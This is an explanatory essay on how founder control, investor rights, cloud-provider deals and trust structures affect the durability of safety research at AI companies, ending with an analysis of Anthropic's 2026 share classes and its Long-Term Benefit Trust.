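# Founder control and the fragility of safety research in AI companies

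## Who controls an AI company, and what safety researchers need from it

Founder control is the power of a company's founders to decide shareholder votes, board seats or management, regardless of how much of the company they own. It has become common among technology companies, and founders still run several of the firms that build the most capable AI models. These firms also employ safety researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as intended and on finding and limiting the harm they could do. The researchers use the company's computers and study its models, so they depend on whoever runs the company. Defenders of founder control argue that a founder who cares about safety can protect this research from investors who want quicker returns. Critics reply that the research is fragile if it depends on one person's goodwill.

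Suppose a chief executive promises a safety team a fixed share of the company's computing power for two years and a say in whether each new model is ready for release. A year later, a rival launches a better product, and engineers elsewhere in the company want the team's computing power. Who can take it away or release a model over the team's objection, and who could stop that person?

### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

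Most American startups incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company, or directs those who do, unless the charter (the company's founding document) provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove them with or without cause. But shareholders cannot run the business themselves, because day-to-day management belongs to the board, as the teaching site Open Casebook explains. If the chief executive takes away the safety team's computers, a majority shareholder who objects has to replace directors, who can then instruct or replace the chief executive. When the chief executive is also the majority shareholder, the power to replace directors belongs to the person who made the decision.

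A board's powers include hiring and firing executives, approving large budget items, and starting a sale or a stock-market listing (Ewens and Malenko, 2025, *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*). A smaller decision, such as moving processors from one team to another, may never reach the directors. If it does, a court is unlikely to help the losing side, because judges defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, as Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way* explains. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. A board can therefore approve a release based on the chief executive's account of the safety tests, without hearing from the people who ran them.

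Directors can delegate most of their powers to a committee, including a safety committee that can stop a release. The committee has only the authority given to it by the board's resolution or the bylaws, and the board can ordinarily revoke authority it granted by resolution. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee.

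All of this concerns formal authority, the right to decide. Other people can hold real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fan and Nguyen report that investors then pressed for a reversal, nearly 670 of some 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and by 22 November Altman was back under a largely new board.

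### Investors' vetoes and the cloud companies

Venture investors usually take preferred stock, which gives them a claim on the proceeds of a sale ahead of common shareholders and contractual rights beyond an ordinary vote. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's American trade body, publishes a model charter for lawyers to adapt. Under the September 2023 version of this *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, preferred shareholders elect some directors, common shareholders elect others, and everyone votes together on the rest. Preferred shareholders must also consent before the company merges, winds itself up, issues shares that rank level with or above theirs, or borrows beyond an agreed sum. The document notes that shareholders may generally use these vetoes in their own economic interest, whereas a director chosen by investors owes duties to the company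 and all its shareholders.

Those vetoes cover money and structure. Some agreements also require the approval of investor-chosen directors before a company hires or dismisses executives or enters a new line of business. A veto lets an investor block a decision but not order an early release, so Ewens and Malenko treat board seats as the more important means of control.

Startups raise funds in stages, and Aran and Pollman argue in *Ousted* that venture capitalists often gain more influence from their ability to withhold the next round than from their voting rights. A refusal also discourages other investors. The National Venture Capital Association's current *Model Legal Documents* provide for funding in instalments due at set times or milestones. If the milestone is a product launch, a safety team that delays the launch also delays the funding.

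AI companies also depend on the suppliers of computing power. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the companies involved to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report, describes the terms. The cloud companies invested billions, and in return the developers committed to spending billions on their partners' clouds. At least one cloud company had a right to be consulted. One developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on a par with those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model itself before launching it there. This gave the cloud company real influence over releases, though the influence was commercial and concerned timing. Such rights, and how the cloud companies used them, varied from deal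 to deal.

Several of the partnerships also gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, and some included the right to sell it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. A safety team that persuades its own executives to shelve a model may therefore also have to find out what the partner is allowed to do with it.

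A supplier can matter this much without holding any votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to list its shares, states that the holders of its non-voting stock are mainly strategic business partners. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports from the same filing that the company has $417 billion of computing and infrastructure leases ahead of it. Bills that large put pressure on a research budget whoever controls the board, because a processor running safety experiments isn't earning revenue to help pay for the leases.

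### From founding to listing

Founders usually start with control and lose it gradually. Ewens and Malenko tracked the boards of 7,780 American startups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. At the first round of funding, founders and other executives held most seats in 47% of companies. At the second round, 36% had shared control, meaning that neither executives nor investors had a majority and independent directors could break a tie. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards.

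Three cases in Fan and Nguyen illustrate how much an investor's control depends on the size of its stake. Insight Partners invested in the software company nCino in 2015 with a right to one board seat, and by 2018 it held more than half the shares. Hyde Park Venture Partners had about 15% of the futures exchange FairX and one of its three directors. It opposed the company's sale to Coinbase and lost the vote. At a struggling cloud-security startup, a rescue financing cut one early investor's stake from 32% to 14% and gave the new investors control of the board.

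Bargaining power explains a good deal of the pattern. When Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, many startups no longer had to buy servers and needed less venture capital. Ewens and Malenko found that investors then became less likely to control boards in the industries that cloud computing affected most, compared with other industries. Overall, investor control after the second funding round fell from 60% among startups first funded in 2003 to about 25% among those first funded in 2013. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, takes enormous sums, which by itself should give investors more board seats. But investors have also competed hard to fund frontier AI companies, which weakens their bargaining position. ECGI's *Board Dynamics over Startup Life Cycle* gives an extreme example of what eager investors will accept in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which raised billions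 with its founder as the only director. The startup data don't show which effect is stronger in AI, because they end in 2017 and leave out companies that never took money from a traditional venture firm.

Founders used to finish giving up control when their companies went public. Aran and Pollman write that in the 1980s and 1990s, investors commonly brought in an experienced executive before the listing, and fewer than half of the companies that listed still had a founder as chief executive. When Google went public in 2004, its founders kept control through shares with unequal voting rights, which about 3% of newly listed companies had that year. In 2017–2019, founder-controlled companies with such shares made up 19% of new listings.

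### Ten votes to one

Dual-class shares are a structure in which some shares carry more votes than others; the term here also covers structures with more than two classes. In the usual form, the founders' shares carry ten votes and everyone else's carry one. Suppose the founders own a fraction s of all the shares, and all of theirs are of the ten-vote kind. They cast 10s votes against 1 − s for everyone else, so they have a majority when

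10s > 1 − s, that is, when s > 1/11, or about 9.1%.

In a company with 1,000 shares, founders who own 100 shares with ten votes each hold 52.6% of the votes if the other 900 shares carry one vote each. The standard objection to this arrangement is that the founders would bear only a tenth of any loss their decisions caused. If the company sells another 200 one-vote shares, the founders' portion of the votes falls to 47.6% and they lose their majority. If the new shares carry no votes, the founders keep 52.6% however many the company sells. Alphabet and Snap have both issued non-voting shares. Palantir's founders have a special class of shares that guarantees them at least 49.99% of the votes.

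Holding a majority of votes does not always give founders control of the board, because a charter can reserve seats for one class of shareholder. Anthropic's founders, for example, are to hold 50.1% of the general vote, while a separate trust elects most of the directors. Aran and Pollman's main finding is that many founders with secure control have still stepped down under pressure from poor results, legal trouble, employees or the public.

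A founder with a majority of the votes can protect the safety team in the example by refusing investors who want the computers back. But the founder can also decide to take the computers away, and the other shareholders will not have the votes to prevent it.

### Public benefit, confidentiality and verification

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors decide how much weight to give each interest, and their duty to balance them does not entitle any research team to a budget.

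A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that forbids revealing specified information. Nearly every technology company has reason to use one, since employees see designs, unreleased results and customers' data. An employee bound only by such an agreement can still criticise the company using public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with true or public facts. Companies often propose one when an employee leaves, in exchange for money.

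"Verification research" has two meanings, and each kind requires different things from a company. In computer science, it means proving mathematically that software meets a specification. For an image classifier f, the specification might be that f(x) = f(x₀) for every x within a distance ε of a picture x₀, meaning that no small change to the picture alters its label. A proof covers every such x, including untested ones, but it guarantees only what the specification states, and nobody has yet written "does not deceive its users" as a formula. In AI governance, verification means checking a claim about a model from outside, such as a developer's claim that the model cannot help a novice make a weapon or that a training run stayed below an agreed size. Researchers who write proofs mainly need time, expertise and the model itself, while outside checkers need access, which the company can refuse,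 and permission to publish unwelcome findings.

### What influence consists of, and how to see it go

Safety researchers' influence consists of the resources, say over releases, freedom to publish and speak, and job security that they have in practice. Job security supports the other three, since people who expect to lose their jobs for objecting will mostly not object. Each of the four can shrink in ways that an observer could in principle record, but similar changes can also have innocent causes.

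| Part of influence | What would count as a loss | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Executives leave a promised allocation unfilled, or move it to product work while the team still has experiments to run | The project has ended, or a cheaper method now does the job |
| Say over releases | Managers launch before the tests finish, drop a required sign-off, or override an objection without giving a reason | The team has seen the results and agrees, or another body has taken over the sign-off with the same powers |
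| Freedom to publish and speak | Internal reviewers block or soften unfavourable findings and pass favourable ones | Reviewers hold back details that would help an attacker, whichever way the findings point |
| Security of post | Managers dismiss or demote people soon after they object | Layoffs fall on all departments alike, or a researcher leaves for a better job |

Resources look the easiest of safety researchers' needs to measure, but they can grow in amount while shrinking as a share of the company's total. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and gives safety research 20. Two years later it has 1,000 and gives safety research 40. The team's computing power has doubled, but its share has fallen from 20% to 4%. Executives who promised the team 20 units have kept their promise, while those who promised 20% have broken it. Even with twice the computing power, the team may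 be worse off, because experiments on the newest models need more of it as the models grow.

A safety team's say over releases is harder to judge. A team that has never blocked a model may have no power to do so, or it may have so much that product managers fix every problem before asking for approval. Counting vetoes can't distinguish between these cases. Better evidence is whether testing finished before launch, whether anyone changed the model or the launch date because of it, and what happened when the team and the executives disagreed.

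Reorganisations cause the most confusion, because they are public and disbanded teams attract press coverage. If the same people continue the same research in other departments, with comparable computing power and someone senior to report to, only the company's structure has changed. If the work stops, or continues only where it helps a product, the reorganisation has weakened safety research even if nobody lost a job. A finished project should leave results behind, and its staff and computers should move to similar research. Changes of priority need more judgement. Researchers can be wrong about their own programmes, and an executive who closes an unpromising line of safety work to fund a better one has not weakened safety research, even if the people who worked on it object. The decision is more credible if researchers with no stake in it find the technical reasons convincing. It deserves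 more suspicion if it comes just after a dispute over a launch and the savings go to the product.

Outsiders can read in the press about departures and disbanded teams, but not about a wait for processors that grows a little longer each month. Researchers who have signed non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements may be unable to describe either, so their silence is weak evidence that all is well.

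## What economic and legal theory predicts

A founder may have the right to overrule a safety researcher but not know enough to want to. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of this situation between a boss and a subordinate. The paper is about ordinary firms, but the boss can represent a founder and the subordinate a safety researcher.

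### When the subordinate decides

The founder and the researcher must choose one of several projects, such as different ways of testing a new AI model, or choose none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some would turn out so badly that an uninformed person would rather choose none than guess. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The founder succeeds with probability E and the researcher with probability e.

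An informed founder picks the project that suits the founder best, whatever the researcher recommends. If only the researcher has found out, the founder approves the researcher's proposal, because on average it beats doing nothing. The researcher then has real authority without any formal authority. If neither has found out, nothing happens. So the researcher decides in effect with probability

(1 − E)e.

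If e is 0.6, the researcher decides 48% of the time under a distracted founder (E = 0.2) and 12% of the time under an attentive one (E = 0.8), although the founder's legal powers are the same in both cases.

Holding e at 0.6 understates the drop in the researcher's real authority. In the model, researchers investigate because they hope to get their way. The more often the founder steps in, the less their investigations are worth to them, so they investigate less. If the researcher's effort is proportional to 1 − E, for example, e falls from 0.6 to 0.15 over the same range, and the researcher's real authority falls to 0.03.

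How much the researcher loses depends on how far the two agree. Aghion and Tirole write the payoffs as

founder: EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of the founder's effort

researcher: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − cost of the researcher's effort

B and b are what each person gains from their own favourite project. The founder gains αB on average when the researcher's favourite goes ahead, and the researcher gains βb when the founder's does, so α and β measure agreement. In the simplest version only two projects are worth considering, and α and β both equal the probability that the two people prefer the same one. The researcher's favourite then goes ahead with probability Eβ + (1 − E)e. With e at 0.6, this gives:

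| | Distracted founder (E = 0.2) | Attentive founder (E = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Aims usually agree (β = 0.9) | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Aims seldom agree (β = 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A researcher who shares the founder's aims does better under an attentive founder, despite having less real authority. This holds when β, the probability that they prefer the same project, exceeds e, the probability that the researcher learns enough to choose one. When β is below e, the researcher gains by keeping the founder uninformed, and Aghion and Tirole show that such a subordinate withholds information that would make the founder's own investigation easier. In safety work, that information could be an early warning about a model. A researcher whom the founder cannot overrule does not have this reason to withhold it.

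A founder could fix this by handing over formal authority, but Aghion and Tirole expect bosses to delegate mainly decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the subordinate. Firms tend to centralise decisions that affect their image or strategy. A founder who followed this pattern would let researchers choose their own experiments but keep the decision on whether to release a model. As an intermediate arrangement, a boss can let a subordinate act without prior approval but keep the right to reverse the action at some loss. The boss will then use that right only when a lot is at stake.

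In the model, a boss with more to gain from a project supervises it more closely. If several equal partners share the gain, each has less reason to check, and the subordinate usually ends up with more real authority, although the result can reverse when additional checking quickly becomes much harder. A founder with a large personal stake in an AI model can therefore be expected to give its safety team less freedom than scattered shareholders would.

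Founders can also gain a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. This restraint benefits a patient boss who will deal with many subordinates over the years, because it keeps them working. Aghion and Tirole point out that it would not be credible in a one-off decision. A founder's habit of deferring to the safety team is therefore least dependable when the company's future seems to depend on a single release.

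The model fits release decisions less well than research projects. It has only one subordinate, but a founder hears proposals from product managers as well as safety researchers. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss in a hurry checks less and approves more. In a race between AI companies, that may help the product managers rather than the safety team. The model also assumes that nothing happens when nobody is informed. At a company that releases AI models unless someone objects, the launch goes ahead even if the safety team hasn't finished its tests. The basic version also leaves out dismissal, which may be what a researcher who blocks a product fears most.

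### Pay and work that is hard to measure

The subordinate in that basic model also earns a fixed wage, but many people at AI companies have shares or bonuses as well. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied how such rewards affect the parts of a job that nobody can measure. Their best-known example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

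In the model, an employee divides attention between two tasks. The employee tires according to the total, so attention to one task makes attention to the other harder. The employee will do some work without a bonus but must be paid to do more. The employer can measure only one of the tasks. If the employer offers a bonus for that task, the employee will give it all their attention, because the other earns nothing. When the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a flat wage, even if the employee doesn't mind risk. On a flat wage, the employee has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the work as the employer asks.

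Rewarding only the output a company can count can make an employee's work less valuable, even if the employee works harder. Suppose an engineering manager divides ten units of effort between new features, which the company can count, and looking for ways a model might fail. Suppose also that the value of the work is the product of the two amounts, a rule invented here to make both tasks essential. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If a bonus for features raises the manager's total effort to 12 but all of it goes to features, the value is 12 × 0 = 0. Safety is an obvious candidate for the neglected task because a prevented failure leaves little to count.

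Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give one employee the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another employee the rest, with nearly flat pay. This is a good argument for a separate safety team. But the two teams still share the same processors, and the executive who allocates them is still responsible for both tasks. If that executive, often the founder, is rewarded for revenue or the company's valuation, he or she has the same incentive to favor the work that is easy to measure.

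The result also depends on the tasks competing with each other. If effort on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task also helps the unmeasured one. Some safety research fits this case, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. Research that might show a model is unfit for release lacks this commercial benefit. Commercial rewards may therefore leave a company with plenty of safety research, but mostly the kind that improves products.

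Holmstrom and Milgrom also expect employers to restrict outside activities most tightly when an employee's performance is hard to measure, because employers cannot keep that employee on task by paying for results. A company may tightly restrict a safety researcher's side projects for this reason rather than to suppress the researcher's findings.

Ownership also changes incentives. A franchisee who owns a fast-food outlet keeps at least 90% of its sales, while the manager of a company-owned outlet typically gets no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this gap to the long-term value of the business, which is hard to measure but which an owner has reason to protect anyway. A founder with a large stake is in the franchisee's position and stands to lose a great deal if a hurried release ruins the company's reputation. But ownership gives the founder no financial reason to prevent harm to people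 outside the company unless that harm eventually costs the company money.

### A vision that investors cannot price

Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, make the fullest legal case for founder control. They note that founders and investors can disagree even when both want the company to make as much money as possible. A founder has what they call an idiosyncratic vision, a plan that the founder sincerely believes will earn more than the market return. Outsiders cannot check some parts of it, because the founder may have only conviction to offer, or may be unable to explain the plan without revealing it to competitors. When a deadline slips, investors cannot tell whether the founder is incompetent or unlucky, and they may reasonably want to pull out, but control lets the founder continue with the plan.

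For example, investors controlled Henry Ford's first car company and wanted cars on sale immediately, while Ford wanted to perfect the design. The investors shut the company down. At the second company, investors lost patience again and replaced Ford with Henry Leland. Ford insisted on keeping control of the third, the Ford Motor Company.

Similarly, an AI founder may believe that thorough safety testing will win customers' trust over ten years, but be unable to prove it to investors who see a rival's product already on sale. A founder who controls the company can finish the tests without having to convince them.

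Goshen and Hamdani define a founder's vision by its financial return, which all shareholders receive in proportion to their holdings. They treat personal satisfaction, fame and political power separately, as benefits that only the founder enjoys. Their argument therefore covers a founder who expects safety to be profitable, but not one who would hold back a profitable model for the public's sake and leave shareholders permanently poorer, which is when a safety team most needs protection. The same argument also supports control by a founder whose vision is to release models faster than anyone else.

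Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that Leland renamed the second company Cadillac and made a success of the car Ford had designed, so Ford's story does not show that the investors were wrong. Their main argument also concerns controllers who own most of the shares as well as most of the votes, and founders with ten-vote shares often do not own most of the shares.

### When the founder's stake shrinks

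Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, argue that the costs of control rise as the controller's stake falls, and they expect such controllers to become more common. The reason is the one behind the standard objection to ten-vote shares: founders bear only their own portion of any loss. If a decision is worth g to the founder personally and costs the company L, a founder who owns a fraction s of the shares comes out ahead whenever

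g > sL.

If the company loses $1 billion, a founder who owns half of it needs a personal gain of more than $500 million to benefit. The threshold is $100 million for an owner of 10% and $20 million for an owner of 2%.

A founder's fitness for the job can also decline. A founder who understood the technology best when the company had twenty employees may no longer do so when it has five thousand, but their shares still carry ten votes each. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E, the probability that the founder is informed, has fallen, and subordinates have gained real authority. The safety team shares in that authority only if the founder now approves its proposals without checking them.

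Bebchuk and Kastiel are concerned with the cost to other investors, so applying their argument to safety research requires a further assumption about what the founder wants. The personal gain g could be fame or the satisfaction of protecting the public. A delay that costs the company $1 billion costs a half-owner $500 million and a 10% owner only $100 million, so the founder with the smaller stake loses less money by being cautious. As founders' stakes shrink, it costs them less to follow their own preferences, good or bad. This threatens safety research only if the founder's preferences conflict with it, and those preferences may change over time.

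The people who would replace the founder have their own preferences. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder may pursue a fanciful vision that increases their personal impact and exposes the company to excessive risk. It says hedge funds also have strong incentives to take big risks, because their managers earn a share of the returns.

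Giving every share one vote might not end a safety team's dependence on a founder who is also chief executive. Hamdani and Kastiel (2023), in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, argue that chief executives with a reputation for being uniquely valuable hold significant power over their boards, and that this power does not come from any formal influence over who becomes a director.

### Employees and suppliers with a stake in the profits

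Both sides of the debate over founder control treat investors as the main source of commercial pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, puts more weight on employees and suppliers.

The theory starts with mission drift, a lasting shift of an organisation's actual priorities away from its stated purpose. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one way this happens, which they call amoral drift. A bidder offers to buy a listed company, planning to raise its profits by, say, polluting more. Many shareholders would prefer a clean company, but each knows that one small holding won't decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and accepts the offer. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and increase pollution themselves before a bidder can. The standard defences, such as dual-class shares and boards modelled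 on those of charitable foundations, take power away from shareholders.

Private AI companies do not have many small shareholders to restrain. According to the chapter, the greater risk to their missions comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits and whose departure could cripple the company. Startups create them because they cannot pay scarce engineers or buy vast amounts of computing power entirely in cash. Holding shares gives employees reason to favour bigger gambles, especially if they could find another job within days, whereas those who live on a salary want a stable employer. In February 2024 a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft, which supplies its servers, cut off access.

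The chapter's main evidence is the staff revolt of November 2023, which brought Altman back, but the inference from it is the weakest part of the argument. Employees who were loyal to Altman, or who thought the directors had behaved recklessly, would have threatened to leave even if they had owned no shares. The chapter acknowledges that its account of what the board misjudged is only speculation. Comparing employees with large and small shareholdings would help separate these motives. Employees have leverage because their skills are scarce, and their shares affect what they use it for. Safety researchers with equally scarce skills could use the same leverage to defend their work, if enough colleagues joined them.

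Still, the argument exposes a gap in the case for founder control, because a founder with a majority of the votes can refuse investors but cannot make engineers stay. Employees may oppose a founder who delays a lucrative release for safety reasons and enthusiastically support one who hurries it.

The chapter considers paying employees in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record, usually over three years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result applies here too, because employees would attend to whatever the safety measure recorded and neglect the rest. Whoever did the measuring would also decide everyone's pay, and some dangers might not appear until long after the three years ended. Another proposal is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. The new shares would dilute existing owners' holdings, which gives those owners a reason to resist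 abandoning the mission. Such loans need lenders who will accept a low return for the sake of the mission, and there may be too few of them to fund frontier AI.

### Handing control to outsiders

A company can also give control to people who have no money at stake. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, uses "aligned structuring" to mean dividing a startup's control and profits to put public interests ahead of profit. OpenAI and Anthropic were the most prominent early adopters. OpenAI placed its business under a nonprofit and capped the returns of investors and employees. Anthropic became a public benefit corporation and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors.

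Weiss sets two conditions for recommending such structures as public policy. They must prevent bad decisions about safety and ethics, and they must not deprive startups of so much capital and talent that society loses more than it gains. Weiss doubts that the best-known versions meet either condition.

Giving outsiders formal powers does not remove the influence that investors, founders and cloud companies have through money, computing power and knowledge. Outsiders who sincerely put the public first may still give in if the alternative is to watch the company fail. They may also know less than insiders. Weiss distinguishes bad decisions caused by conflicting interests from those caused by failing to see a danger. Disinterested trustees reduce conflicts of interest, but a founder who works with the technology every day may be better at spotting danger.

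How much the outsiders' lack of expertise matters depends on who informs them. Trustees who know little will tend to approve what an informed person recommends, as the boss does in Aghion and Tirole's model. If all their information comes through the chief executive, the chief executive has the real authority, but safety researchers gain some of it if they report to the trustees directly. Weiss's objection is therefore strong against a trust without staff or access of its own, and weaker against one whose trustees hear from the safety team in private.

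Profit caps don't limit everything an investor can gain from a startup. A large technology company may invest mainly to get early access to the startup's models, or may earn its money back through other contracts. OpenAI's caps also allowed some investors up to a hundred times their money. An investor who had put in $10 million could gain from every rise in value until the holding was worth $1 billion, so the cap changed the investor's incentives little until the holding approached that value.

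Weiss adds that capped investors become more cautious about money and less willing to give up value today for a possible gain later, including a gain from stricter safety standards. This prediction is less certain, because an investor close to the cap has little to gain from a risky launch and a lot to lose from a disaster, and so has reason to want more testing. A cap helps or hurts depending on whether investors see safety work as insurance or as a speculative investment.

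Weiss thinks changing the company's legal form may add little. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already favour safety if they can plausibly connect it with long-term value, because courts largely defer to them. Investors in Silicon Valley also rarely sue, because they worry about their reputations.

Whether these structures deter investors is harder to judge. OpenAI justified moving away from its original structure by saying that donations and capped profits could not pay for what it was trying to build, which supports Weiss's conclusion. But investors have competed to fund Anthropic despite its trust. The leading companies may be able to adopt structures that would scare investors away from an ordinary startup, and Weiss's conclusion is about most startups rather than these few.

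### Calculating fragility

Several of these disputes depend on how long a protector will last and whether a second one would make any difference. The fragility of a safety agenda can be defined as the probability that it loses its protection within a given period. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose one person, perhaps a founder, protects the agenda, and each year there is a 10% chance that the protection lapses for good. The founder might leave, lose control or have a change of heart. The probability that the agenda survives seven years is

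0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

Now add a second protector, such as an independent board committee, with the same yearly risk. Suppose that either can keep the agenda going alone and that their lapses are unrelated. The agenda fails only if both have lapsed, so it survives with probability

1 − (1 − 0.48)² ≈ 0.73.

If whatever removes one protector always removes the other, the second adds nothing and the probability is 0.48 again. Most real pairs would fall in between. Suppose an event that removes both has a 5% chance of happening each year, and each protector also faces a separate risk that brings its total yearly risk to 10%. The agenda then survives with probability 0.63.

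| Invented arrangement | Chance of surviving seven years |
|---|---|
| One protector, 10% yearly risk | 0.48 |
| One steadier protector, 5% yearly risk | 0.70 |
| Two protectors with unrelated risks, either sufficient | 0.73 |
| Two protectors who share about half their risk, either sufficient | 0.63 |
| Two protectors who always lapse together | 0.48 |
| Two people with unrelated risks, both of whom must stay supportive | 0.23 |

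In the table, one steady founder protects the research almost as well as two independent protectors who are each twice as likely to lapse. Defenders of founder control can fairly argue that a committed founder is the steadier protector, and that investors who want returns within a few years would abandon the research sooner. Adding people to a decision does not always help. If both the founder and the board must approve the budget every year, as in the last row, either can end the research, which makes it more fragile than under the founder alone.

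Assuming a constant yearly risk makes founder control look safer than it is if founders' stakes and fitness decline with time. Suppose the risk starts at 4% and rises by two percentage points a year. A research agenda's chance of surviving the first seven years is 0.47, almost the same as with a constant 10% risk. But an agenda that gets that far has only a 0.15 chance of surviving the next seven, compared with 0.48 at the constant rate. A founder's good record in the early years would give little warning of the higher risk later.

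It is also hard to judge from a company's charter whether a founder and a trust protect safety research independently. Trustees who learn about safety problems only from the founder may fail to act just when the founder stops caring. If the founder and the trust both depend on the same cloud company for computing power, a threat to withdraw it puts pressure on both at once. A mass resignation could do the same.

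## What company charters and share filings allow

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which required it to disclose who controls the company. It filed a registration statement on 26 October and a final prospectus on 19 November, the day trading began. The sale covered 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.34 billion, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The buyers have almost no say in running the company.

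For OpenAI, the most informative document is an agreement it signed in October 2025 with California's attorney general, whose office oversees the state's charities. Such documents establish who has the formal authority to take actions such as removing a director or halting a release.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares, three of which carry voting powers but no claim on profits. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains most of them in detail.

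| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share in the general vote, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
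| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats. The general vote fills the other three and decides shareholder proposals. If every public investor backed rival candidates for those three seats, the investors would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

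Class N keeps some large suppliers from voting, but they have other kinds of leverage. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November. Broadcom already supplied Anthropic with computing equipment and offered to lend it the money to pay for that equipment. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, and the further financing that Anthropic could request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. The conditions on that financing may give Google more influence than a few percent of the votes would.

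Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a concurrent private sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Public shareholders can't vote down a decision to delay a release, but Anthropic may have to ask them for money again.

### The founders' company

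The Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose members are chief executive Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann is not a member, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder.

Before the listing, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes, and their holdings were small compared with those of other technology founders, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Unlike shares with ten votes each, the Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, no matter how much stock Anthropic issues. A founder could give away 98% of their own shares and still have a say in how the LLC votes.

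Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, and together they own 10%. After the gifts they would together own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote. A decision that costs the company $1 billion would cost each founder about $14 million today, but less than $3 million after the gifts. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, this should worry other shareholders, though it would also mean the founders lose less money by being cautious.

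A majority of the founders still in the LLC decides how to vote the Class F share. If there is no majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders favour a proposal by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes split the same way and the proposal passes with 60%. Class A shareholders therefore decide the outcome when the founders are divided, which the structure normally prevents.

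While all seven founders remain, four must agree on how to direct 50.1% of the votes, so Dario Amodei cannot do so alone or with his sister Daniela. The group includes at least one safety researcher, Olah, who has led Anthropic's research into the inner workings of AI models. But if four founders leave, two of the remaining three can direct the same share, and those two could be the Amodeis. The founders lose this share once their number has been below three for 90 days. It has no fixed end date, and Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely.

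After the share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that companies once favoured such staggered boards as a defence against hostile takeovers, although most large American companies have since moved to annual elections. A buyer of most of the Class A shares would have to wait years to replace all the directors shareholders elect. Even then, the buyer would not have a majority while the trust chose four of the seven directors. Anthropic's safety researchers would have some protection from a new owner, but public investors would have more influence than they do now.

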